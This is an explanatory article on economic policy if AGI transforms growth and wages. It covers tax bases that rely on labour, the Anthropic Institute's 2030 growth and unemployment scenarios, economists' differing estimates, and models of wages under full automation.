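# Economic policy for AGI: taxes, income support, public ownership and planning if AI transforms growth and wages

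## What governments would have to decide, and the economics needed to follow it

Economic policy for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the part of public economics that covers how governments could use taxes, income support, public ownership and investment if AI became able to do most or all paid work. Rich countries typically raise around half of their tax revenue from people's earnings, and some raise much more. If machines took over much of the work, total output could grow quickly while wages shrank to a minor source of income. A government would then lose part of its main tax base just as more people needed help. Nobody knows whether this will happen, or how far it would go.

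Social insurance benefits depend on work too, as the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek points out in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024): people draw a pension after decades of employment and unemployment pay when they lose a job, and in many countries their health cover comes with the job. US law ties each new retiree's starting pension to wages, according to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, so a long stall in pay would hold down pensions even during a boom. Central banks can't do much about any of this. In slides on the Bank of England's website, Korinek calls monetary policy a "blunt instrument" when labour market disruption cuts demand in particular sectors, and assigns the response to fiscal policy, meaning taxes and public spending.

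### AGI and transformative AI

Definitions of AGI differ in how much work a system must be able to do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Korinek's definition requires human-level performance on all cognitive tasks. In the abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh require every task a person can perform. The most useful definition for economic policy is fairly narrow: AI that matches or exceeds people across most economically valuable cognitive work, roughly the work someone could do at a desk.

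Transformative AI means machines, including robots, that can do essentially all economically valuable work. Korinek and Lockwood base their tax theory on this definition in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, but the term is not always used this way. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they told contributors to a September 2025 conference to assume that transformative AI exists and work out what follows. One description they offered was a "country of geniuses in a data center", which does not include robots.

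Economists like the stronger assumption because AGI alone leaves the effect on wages unclear. If a system can do the accounts but can't fix a pipe, redundant accountants can still look for physical work. Plumbers may even earn more, since richer customers want more plumbing done. Wages then depend on how much of this work remains and how many people compete for it. Assuming that none remains gives the model a simple limiting case, but the real economy may not reach it. A machine that can do a job may cost more than the person who does it now, and customers may still want a human being for some things. Korinek's examples include childcare, football and religious services.

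### A small economy, before and after

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and produces $10 million of goods and services a year. Employers pay $6 million in wages, and the other $4 million goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and software. The labour share of income is therefore 60% and the capital share is 40%. Productivity, measured as output per worker, is $100,000 a year. The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%.

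Then AI raises output by half while the wage bill falls by half.

| | Before | After AI, same tax rates | After AI, 30% tax on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $10.0m | $15.0m | $15.0m |
| Wages | $6.0m | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| Capital income | $4.0m | $12.0m | $12.0m |
| Tax revenue | $2.4m | $2.7m | $4.5m |
| Revenue as a share of output | 24% | 18% | 30% |
| Workers' income after tax and any new transfer | $4.2m | $2.1m | $4.2m |
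| Owners' income after tax | $3.4m | $10.2m | $8.4m |

Productivity has risen to $150,000 a worker while average pay has fallen from $60,000 to $30,000, so the labour share is now 20%. Productivity and pay have usually risen together, but they don't have to. At the old tax rates, the government collects slightly more money than before but a much smaller share of output, and workers have lost $2.1 million of take-home pay in total.

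In the last column the government taxes capital income at the same 30% as wages. It can replace all the lost take-home pay and still spend $2.4 million on everything else, and the owners remain far better off than they were at the start. Korinek argues more generally that a "small sliver" of the extra output could compensate workers. In this example compensation takes 14% of output, which isn't small, though the share would shrink if growth continued. The more serious problem is that the result depends on owners continuing to build machines, and keeping them in the country, after their tax rate has doubled, and most of the disagreement about taxing AI is over whether they would.

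Whether the wage bill falls depends largely on how easily machines replace labour. In the starting example, firms spend $4 million on capital for every $6 million on wages, so the labour share is 60%. Suppose the cost of using a machine halves relative to the cost of a worker. If firms respond by using three times as many machines per worker, they spend $6 million on machines for every $6 million on wages, and the labour share falls to 50%. Machines and labour are then gross substitutes. If firms can use only one and a half times as many, they spend $3 million on machines for every $6 million on wages, and the labour share rises to 67%. Machines and labour are then gross complements. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for gross substitutes, below 1 for gross complements, and exactly 1 when the shares don't change.

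Wages can rise even if labour's share of output falls. If output doubled from $10 million to $20 million while the labour share fell from 60% to 50%, the wage bill would still rise from $6 million to $10 million. Korinek argues that pay rose alongside a roughly 20-fold increase in output during the industrial age because labour was the scarce input. His model of AGI takes the opposite extreme, in which machines replace workers one for one, so labour is no longer especially scarce.

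### Normal returns and rents

Capital income also has two parts, and the difference between them matters a lot for taxes. Suppose the capital in the original economy cost $50 million, and investors won't put money into anything this risky for less than 6% a year. Then $3 million of the $4 million is a normal return, the risk-adjusted return needed to attract the investment. The remaining $1 million is economic rent, a return above what is needed to induce the activity. It might come from a plot of land next to the harbour. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) lists sources of rent that would matter more in an AI economy, including radio spectrum, datasets that nobody can replicate, and monopoly profits.

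A tax on half the rent from the harbour plot does not change how the owner uses it. But a 30% tax on the normal return cuts what an owner earns on a machine from 6% to 4.2%, and investors who insist on 6% will not buy the next one. For this reason the standard advice from tax theory, as Korinek and Lockwood summarise it, is to exempt the normal return and tax rents heavily. They admit that some economists disagree, including Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, who recommend taxing capital income without this exemption.

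Telling the two apart is difficult in practice. Suppose investors put $10 million into each of ten AI start-ups. Nine fail, and the tenth pays back $106 million. The investors have made 6% overall, but a tax inspector who looks only at the winner will see an enormous rent.

### How a rich state pays its bills now

In 2024, governments at all levels in the United States collected taxes worth 25.6% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. The figure was 38.0% in Germany and averaged 34.1% across the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. These figures come from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), which breaks revenue down by type of tax only up to 2023.

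| Share of total tax revenue, 2023 (%) | United States | Germany | OECD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 40.0 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| Social security contributions | 23.5 | 38.4 | 25.5 |
| Taxes on goods and services | 16.6 | 26.7 | 31.2 |
| Corporate income tax | 8.6 | 6.0 | 11.9 |
| Property taxes | 11.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

If personal income tax and social contributions count as taxes on labour, and corporate and property taxes as taxes on capital, then American tax revenue is about 64% from labour, 17% from consumption and 20% from capital. The German shares are 65%, 27% and 9%. The OECD's *Personal and property taxes* uses the same shortcut for labour. This shortcut overstates labour's share, because people also pay income tax on dividends, rents and capital gains.

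These figures can be partly corrected. Korinek and Lockwood attribute about one-fifth of US federal income tax on individuals to business and investment income. If the same proportion held for state and local income taxes, which is a rough assumption, the US split would become 56% labour (still including tax on retirement income), 17% consumption and 28% capital. For Germany, the OECD (2025) traces 19.6% of personal income tax to self-employment, where pay and profit are hard to separate, so about 5 points of Germany's 65% could count as either labour or capital.

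The US federal government depends more on taxing labour than all levels of US government combined. Payroll taxes bring in about 36% of federal revenue and individual income tax about 49%. If four fifths of the income tax is counted as a tax on labour, labour provides about three quarters of federal revenue. The federal government has no value-added tax to rely on if that revenue falls, while Germany gets 18.5% of its revenue from one.

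So far, the tax data show no sign that the tax base is shrinking. The OECD (2025) reports that labour taxes drove the OECD average to a record high in 2024. In the European Union, labour taxes rose slightly that year, from 51.1% to 51.5% of tax revenue, while consumption taxes made up 26.8% and capital taxes 21.6% (European Commission, 2026). If anything, governments are becoming more dependent on wages, so they would lose more revenue if wages fell.

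Faster growth would not automatically cover the gap, because the United States taxes capital income lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the extra capital income from AI would face a federal rate of about 15%, against an average of 25.9% on the income of the richest fifth of households. They start from a rate of roughly 10% on new investments that earn only the normal return, and 28% on existing assets and above-normal returns. They assume that AI income would be half of each, which gives 19%, and then subtract 4 points for evasion. In their most extreme scenario, AI boosts productivity growth twice as much as in a milder one, but all the gains go to capital, so federal debt after 30 years is the same in both, lower than the official projection by 49% of GDP. The half-and-half split is a guess, and a larger share of above-normal returns would raise more revenue.

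### From automation debates to bills

People have long worried that machines will take their jobs, and those who doubted it have usually been right so far. In *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Pethokoukis (2022) wrote, "The machines have never taken all the jobs", but allowed that the alarmists might eventually be right. Economists held their first big conference on AI in 2017 and mostly discussed systems that did one narrow task well. Korinek's 2024 paper, written for a conference of the Peterson Institute and the International Monetary Fund, assumed AGI and set out eight policy challenges: income distribution, education, social and political stability, macroeconomic policy, antitrust, intellectual property, the environment and global governance. In 2026 the subject reached legislatures, with Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to give the public a share in AI companies.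 Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic circulated policy memos proposing shorter working weeks, public wealth funds and a modernised tax system. Korinek, whose work shapes much of this field, has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council.

### The decisions, in order

Korinek sorts the problems by field. A finance ministry would need to take them in a different order, because its answer to one question limits what it can sensibly do about the next.

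1. Which scenarios should it plan for? Published ones run from an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth a year to an economy that grows by 18% a year, and no single budget suits both.
2. What do the data say so far? Wages, employment and the labour share might already favour some scenarios over others, or it might be too early to tell.
3. Whom should it support? Retraining suits a worker between jobs. It does little for someone whose skills no employer will want again, and a payment to everybody costs far more than a payment to those who lost out.
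4. What should it tax? Korinek and Lockwood would move from labour to consumption, and to the capital of AI systems only much later. Other proposals go straight for robots, computing power or the output of AI models.
5. What should the public own? A government with shares in AI companies receives part of the profits as an owner, without a new tax. It also has to buy the shares or get them some other way, and it carries the loss if the boom fails.
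6. What should it build, and should it borrow to do so? Faster growth would make old debts easier to carry, but it would probably raise interest rates as well.
7. What can it do about borders? The 30% tax in the small economy works only if the machines stay put. A country with no AI companies has a worse problem, since the profits arise abroad, and Korinek notes that no global institution exists to redistribute on that scale.
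8. When should it act? New taxes and funds take years to set up, and a ministry that waits for clear evidence may find the wages already gone. One that moves early may pay heavily for a transformation that never comes. Dynan and colleagues decline to put probabilities on their scenarios and look for policies that would do reasonably well in several of them.

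## Setting out scenarios for growth, jobs and wages to 2030

Any budget for an AI economy depends on a guess about how AI will affect output and pay, and most published guesses are hard to compare because they come from different models. In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published a single model that covers most of the range of these guesses. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use it to work out what the US economy would look like at the start of 2030 if AI brought modest, substantial or extreme change. They assign no probabilities to the three scenarios.

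Anthropic sells AI, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes Korinek as an economist at the company. But the authors list every assumption and provide an online tool, so readers can change any number they distrust and see how the results change.

### Six assumptions about AI and work

The model treats the economy as a huge number of tasks. A task is a type of work, such as reviewing contracts, and each contract review is one instance of it. The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) account for 62% of employment, and AI affects only their work. The other group contains everyone else, from cooks to electricians. This division is crude. Registered nurses are classed as cognitive workers along with other healthcare practitioners, but nursing is also the paper's example of a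 job that a redundant software engineer couldn't quickly take up.

The scenarios differ mainly in six assumptions.

| | Starting point | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: share of all tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use: share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per instance, in logs | 0.30–0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
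| Share of AI work done without a worker | about 50–75% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task lost to automation | about 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Strength of job search outside one's own group (inside = 1) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

A gain of 0.45 in logs means that a worker using AI gets through 57% more of the task in an hour, or that each instance costs 36% less. A gain of 0.80 more than doubles productivity.

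The starting points rest on evidence of mixed quality. The estimate of reach is the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already use Anthropic's model Claude, with assistance counted at half. In a Census Bureau survey, 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, but the starting value for use is 10% because a firm with AI still does most of its work without it. About half of the conversations in Claude's chat app look like automation, as do three quarters of those through its programming interface. New tasks for people roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987 and appeared at about half its rate over the next three decades, so the extreme scenario's assumption of no new tasks departs from the postwar record.

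The last row shows how hard it is to change occupation. In normal times, 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who find a job find it in the other group. Managers and professionals switch much less often than sales and office staff, and switching would presumably be harder if many people tried at once, so it is harder in the two more disruptive scenarios. Nobody has data on this, because AI has not yet displaced workers on that scale.

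### What 2030 looks like

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
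| Wage in all other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario adds about ten months of ordinary growth, which most people would not notice. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than in the best year of the dot-com boom, and the labour share falls about four points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario, which has no precedent, unemployment among cognitive workers rises far above any postwar national rate, while GDP grows fast enough to double in about four and a half years.

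All three scenarios start from the same figures in mid-2026, when AI performs 1.4% of the economy's work, so they barely differ at first. Their growth curves put that share at 1.6% in the modest scenario and 2.6% in the extreme one at the start of 2027, 2.2% and 7.4% a year later, and 4% and 30% by 2030. Almost all of the divergence in GDP comes after 2027, so a ministry could watch the economy for another year without learning much about which path it was on.

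Wages outside cognitive work rise in the model because demand for that work grows faster than workers can move into it, which is also why plumbers might earn more under AGI. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that accompanies the model, gives the example of faster designs and permits leading to more construction projects, which increase demand for builders. Programmers can't quickly become builders, so builders' pay rises.

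Whether AI harms cognitive workers more through lower pay or lost jobs depends on how quickly employers cut wages. The main results assume that wages make half of the necessary adjustment each year. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted at once, cognitive workers' pay would be 42% below its no-AI path, but only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If wages made only a tenth of the adjustment each year, pay would be 2.8% above that path, but 24% would be unemployed. Wage top-ups would help in the first case but do little in the second.

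Total labour income, the most important result for the tax base, is only 0.5% higher in the extreme scenario than it would have been without AI, even though GDP is a third larger. Capital income is 81% higher. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31% less than they otherwise would, and Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up the difference would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined.

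### From productivity to GDP

Part of this can be checked by hand. Multiplying reach, use and gain by labour's 60% share of income gives the approximate rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is the extra output an economy gets from the same labour and capital. For the substantial scenario:

0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.0324, or about 3.2%.

The full model gives 3.1%, which includes a small contribution from faster research. The shortcut, Hulten's theorem, works because a 10% saving on something that makes up 5% of costs lowers total costs by 0.5%. This calculation is the same whether AI replaces workers or helps them, but who gets the money depends heavily on which it does.

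GDP rises by 8.3%, far more than productivity does, because firms also add capital. Automated work needs computers and buildings to house them, so the capital stock grows 13.8% larger than it would otherwise have been. Capital earns about 40% of income, so the extra capital adds roughly 0.4 × 13.8 = 5.5% to GDP. The productivity gain brings the total to 8.6%, and higher unemployment lowers it by about half a point.

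The scenarios assume that investors supply 3% more capital when its rental price rises by 1%. This response is half of a published long-run estimate, but still larger than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. The justification is that computing power can draw on a world capital market and that companies can build it in a year or two. The wage results depend heavily on whether this assumption is right.

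| Extra capital when its rental price rises by 1% | 1% | 3% | 6% | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: GDP | +6.4% | +8.3% | +9.1% | +10.0% |
| Substantial: average wage | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Extreme: GDP | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Extreme: average wage | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |

In the extreme scenario, the same AI can leave the average wage 30% above its no-AI path or 9% below it. When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, and the increase can exceed the productivity gain.

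The paper also models a case that should worry a finance minister more than the extreme scenario, because redistribution is much harder in it than in an economy that has grown by a third. AI has the reach, use and gain of the substantial scenario, but it replaces workers as completely as in the extreme one, and capital is scarce. GDP is then 7.2% higher, while labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of no-AI GDP. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would use up 84% of the GDP gain.

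### What the American public expects

The team also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. It asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Just over half (52%) expect AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030. For the Nobel-level discovery, 39% expect AI to be capable of it by then and 40% say it never will be. The survey also asked how much people would use AI, how much time it would save and how often it would work alone. The median estimate of how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation was about eight months, compared with three for a normal job search.

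When each person's answers were run through the model, the median result was GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6%, close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's web page rounds these figures more coarsely, to 10% and around 5%. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain over the no-AI path ranged from 3% to 19%.

This is weaker evidence of public opinion than it looks. Respondents did not forecast GDP, and only 3,259 people answered all five questions for 2030. The values for everything the survey left out, including new tasks and the supply of capital, came from the substantial scenario, which pulls the results towards that scenario. The estimate of AI's abilities also depends on how the question is asked. Answers about a list of eight tasks imply that AI will be able to do 71% of cognitive work by 2030, but when cognitive workers were asked about their own hours,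 the median answer was 27%. The lower figure would mean that AI could do about 17% of all tasks, which is below the modest scenario.

### Why economists' estimates are so far apart

Experts disagree even more than the public does. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) finds forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth ranging from 0.1% to 30%. On an annual basis, the gap between the forecast of the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and Korinek's fastest scenario is more than 200-fold. Shenk describes it as 25-fold because he compares a ten-year total with a yearly rate.

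Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses the same shortcut as the scenario model. He estimates that 20% of US work is exposed to AI and that firms could profitably hand over 23% of that within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all work. Trials of AI tools showed average labour savings of 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the exposed work, so the overall saving is 14.4%. Then:

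0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% more productivity after ten years.

With the investment that would follow, GDP rises by 0.93% to 1.16%, or by up to 1.56% if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high. The trials covered tasks that are easy to learn because success is easy to recognise, and he expects only a quarter of the benefit on harder tasks such as diagnosing a patient. This lowers his upper estimates to 0.53% for productivity and 0.90% for GDP. His view had hardly changed by June 2026, when Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, gave his estimate as roughly 0.55%.

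Acemoglu's ten-year figure is almost the same as the modest scenario's 0.7% productivity gain by 2030. The extreme scenario's inputs give a gain of about 14%, about 22 times as much. The gain is larger mainly because AI does 30% of all work instead of 4.6%, but also because it saves about three times as much on each piece of work.

Both of Acemoglu's inputs look dated. He took the 23% from a study of computer vision and applied it to all AI, while warning that this was "not an innocuous step". The savings come from early tools, including one trial with ChatGPT-3.5. His arithmetic is sound, but the result is an estimate of what AI of that generation could do for the economy and a poor guide to much more capable systems.

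Capable AI systems may still spread slowly. Shenk gives the example of medical imaging. He says AI outperforms most radiologists, but a hospital must deal with device regulation, malpractice liability and insurance codes before using it. In the scenario model, such obstacles reduce AI's use without changing its reach. If AI's reach were 50% of tasks, as in the extreme scenario, but firms used it for only a fifth of those tasks, it would do 10% of the economy's work, less than in the substantial scenario.

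### Bottleneck tasks

Charles Jones, a co-author of the scenario model, has a different reason for expecting slow growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes him as saying that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. He argues that this is because production is a chain of tasks whose weakest link limits the result. Economists also call this the O-ring theory, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

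Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn the idea into a formula. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. At an elasticity of 0.5, which the scenario model also uses, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Doing the same for cognitive work worth a third of GDP would add 50%, and at Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3 it would add less than 20%.

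Those numbers are low partly because the formula assumes nothing else changes, so the people whose jobs have gone stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the number of workers in those jobs would double, and the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be nearly 50% instead. Much of the benefit therefore depends on how easily people can change occupation.

Over longer periods the bottlenecks may disappear. In preliminary work, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need a person.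 At the historical pace, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether or not some tasks will always need people, so nobody could tell from growth over the next few decades whether full automation is possible.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) reached a similar conclusion in theory. They found that bottlenecks can hold growth back, but that growth can explode if AI fully automates both production and research. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will speed up only if automation removes the vast majority of weak links. Until then, even though a computer can invert a matrix in an instant, growth is limited by the tasks people still have to do, such as deciding which matrix to invert.

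### AI that speeds up AI research

The case for explosive growth rests on AI taking over that kind of decision too. Ideas normally get harder to find. The scenario model assumes that doubling research effort, and keeping it doubled, eventually raises the economy's stock of ideas by about 27%. If research effort then rose by the same 27%, it would add another 9%, the next round would add 3%, and the process would fade out. But if doubling the effort put into AI software more than doubled its quality, the better software would do more research, each round of improvement would be bigger than the last, and growth would keep accelerating.

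*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how money can strengthen the process. More capable AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more computing power to train, run and experiment on AI. The same loop can operate inside one AI company, with revenue in place of GDP. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine the loops and find that growth explodes if together they outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In their simple simulation, where AI does all software research and 5% of research in other fields, output heads towards infinity within six years. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the result means that growth would accelerate until something outside the model limited it.

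The main dispute is over what limits the feedback loop might run into. A thousand AI researchers can't work a thousand times faster than one if each experiment has to wait for the last, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that such limits could delay an explosion. In an essay on the same mathematics, Toby Ord concludes that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that the time AI takes to complete each cycle of the loop matters a lot. Davidson and colleagues respond to the bottleneck argument by saying that explosive growth still happens if automation spreads through the remaining tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti would agree with that condition, but even the fastest case in their simulations takes more than 30 years.

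The scenario model leaves out the loop, although Korinek is an author of both papers. In the model, research gets the same share of GDP with or without AI, so AI adds to research only by making GDP larger. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% bigger by 2030. The authors set AI's own improvement by hand, as an input. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, so in effect the authors assume the loop's results without calculating how fast it would run. They describe their research effect as "likely a lower bound", and more than one outside reviewer told them they might be underestimating it.

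### Robots, falling demand and financial crises

The model also assumes that robots make no rapid progress, which is largely why it stops at 2030. The 33.6% wage gain for non-cognitive workers depends on this assumption. A machine that could wire a house would add to GDP but remove the scarcity that raises electricians' pay, and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into. A later section covers the consequences of full automation.

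A second omission is falling demand. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model calculates GDP from the supply side alone, without accounting for whether anyone can afford to buy the output. People who lose their jobs spend less, so the shops and restaurants they used to visit lay off staff too. The 11.9% unemployment rate in the extreme scenario does not include these further layoffs. The model also leaves out the extra demand from data centre construction, which would add jobs while the boom lasted.

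It also understates how much pay people lose when they change jobs. It assumes that a displaced manager who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, whereas studies of displaced workers find pay losses of 10% to 20%, mostly among those who switch occupation. Some reviewers doubted that the exposed occupations would shrink at all.

Financial crises are also missing, and one could do more damage during a shift to AI than in an ordinary recession. If investors lost confidence in AI and stopped financing data centres, capital would become scarce just as firms were relying on it to replace workers. In the model, the average wage falls instead of rising when capital is scarce.

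## Working out what full automation would do to wages and wealth

If robots could also do physical work, which the scenarios for 2030 rule out, pay across the economy would depend on whether capital still needed labour or could replace it. Economists usually study this with a formula that holds the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour constant, however much capital there is.

### Ten times as much capital

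Take an economy in which each worker produces $100,000 a year and earns $60,000 of it, and suppose capital per worker rises tenfold. The formula gives the new division of income:

capital income ÷ labour income = (40 ÷ 60) × 10^((σ − 1) / σ),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is −1, so the ratio drops from 0.67 to 0.067 and the labour share rises to about 94%. At an elasticity of 2 the exponent is ½, the ratio rises to 2.1, and the labour share falls to about 32%.

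| Per worker | Start | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $100,000 | $156,300 | $347,800 |
| Wage | $60,000 | $146,500 | $111,900 |
| Capital income | $40,000 | $9,800 | $235,900 |
| Labour share | 60% | 94% | 32% |

Wages rise in both cases. At an elasticity of 2, workers earn 86% more than before, even though their share of income has nearly halved.

At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in capital cuts the owners' total income by three quarters, because there aren't enough workers to use all the machines. Investors would stop building long before that point. In this formula, extra machines never reduce pay. Wages can fall only if machines become able to do things that only people could do before.

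### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024) model that change by dividing all work into very small tasks and ranking them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Walking over rough ground is easy for people but ranks high, because it takes a machine far more computing than adding up a column of figures. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity as well as a person can, but none above it, and that level rises every year. The tasks are gross complements, meaning that doing more of one can't easily make up for doing less of another.

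Automating a task raises output, which tends to raise wages, but it also pushes workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. The second effect eventually outweighs the first if nobody adds capital. Korinek and Suh start with machines doing 61% of tasks and labour receiving 66% of income. If machines advanced to 82% of tasks with no new investment, their formula implies that wages would fall by 64%. People would still have 18% of tasks to themselves, but so many would compete for those tasks that a worker would earn no more than the machine that could replace them.

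Investment works in the other direction, since more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by a fixed percentage each year but never reaches zero, the outcome depends on how fast capital can grow. In Korinek and Suh's example, a machine earns half its cost every year. Subtracting 10% for depreciation and 4% for people's impatience leaves 36%, and households' preference for smooth consumption halves that, so capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. Their results imply the following.

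| Yearly fall in human-only tasks | Long-run output growth | Long-run wage growth | Long-run labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 15% | 18% | 6% | 0% |
| 20% | 18% | 0%, after a fall | 0% |

In the third row, pay doubles every 12 years while the labour share disappears. (The paper's proposition gives a labour share of one for this case, but the paper's growth rates imply zero.) No economy today offers a 50% return on ordinary machines, so the growth rates aren't forecasts. They still show a useful pattern, in which faster automation helps workers up to a point and then hurts them.

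If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation in 20 years and in 5, a range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In the 20-year case, wages rise a little, then collapse before machines can do every task. In the five-year case, they collapse after about three years. Wages also collapse in a third simulation, where a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, but they start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up. Early on, a ministry would struggle to tell this case from the five-year one, although it calls for temporary rather than permanent support. Korinek concludes from such differences that policy has to be adaptive.

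The outlook for wages is worse if production depends on a scarce resource such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh assume that such a resource receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, even if the tasks only humans can do shrink by just 1% a year. The shortage eventually limits investment while automation continues. This result assumes no other technical progress, and finding ways to use less land or fewer minerals would ease the constraint.

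### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Full automation would not necessarily push wages to zero. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy where computers can do any job given enough computing power. Suppose replacing an accountant takes computing power that could earn $30,000 a year in some other use. A firm would pay a human accountant up to $30,000, because hiring one frees the computing power for that other use. As the economy adds computers, output keeps growing, but the accountant's wage stays near $30,000.

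Some jobs might remain entirely human. Restrepo distinguishes work that growth requires, such as producing energy, from work that could stay at its present level while everything else expanded, such as hospitality or the arts. Computers eventually do all of the essential work. People may keep some of the rest, but the cost of computing limits their pay there too, since firms would automate any job that computers could do for less.

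Restrepo also concludes that the labour share can't exceed the share of the economy's computing power that comes from human brains. At the low end of his estimates, a brain performs 10^16 operations a second, so eight billion people provide nearly 10^26, compared with about 10^21 from the world's computers. Computing power from machines would have to grow about 80,000-fold, or sixteen doublings, before this limit fell to a half. Restrepo cites an estimate that it could reach 10^54 operations a second in the very long run, when labour's share of income would be close to zero. But brains are a poor guide to how much computing power it takes to replace workers. If software needed far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job, the limit would fall much sooner.

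Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up below their level before AGI. Workers could in principle move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh because the two papers assume different starting economies. Restrepo's has no computers, so its workers don't depend on machines that other people own. Korinek and Suh's workers start with plenty of capital, which makes their wages high, and they would be much poorer if they left without it. Full automation in their model cuts wages to what people would earn with no useful machines, 64% below the starting wage. Restrepo's guarantee therefore allows a very large pay cut compared with today. It also covers workers only as a group, so particular occupations can lose, and he accepts that the argument fails if the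 zone has to compete with the AGI economy for land or energy.

How suddenly the losses come depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually, and total wages rise throughout the transition. If computing power is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate certain tasks, firms automate each one as soon as someone finds a method. Workers whose skills at that task were scarce then lose that advantage at once.

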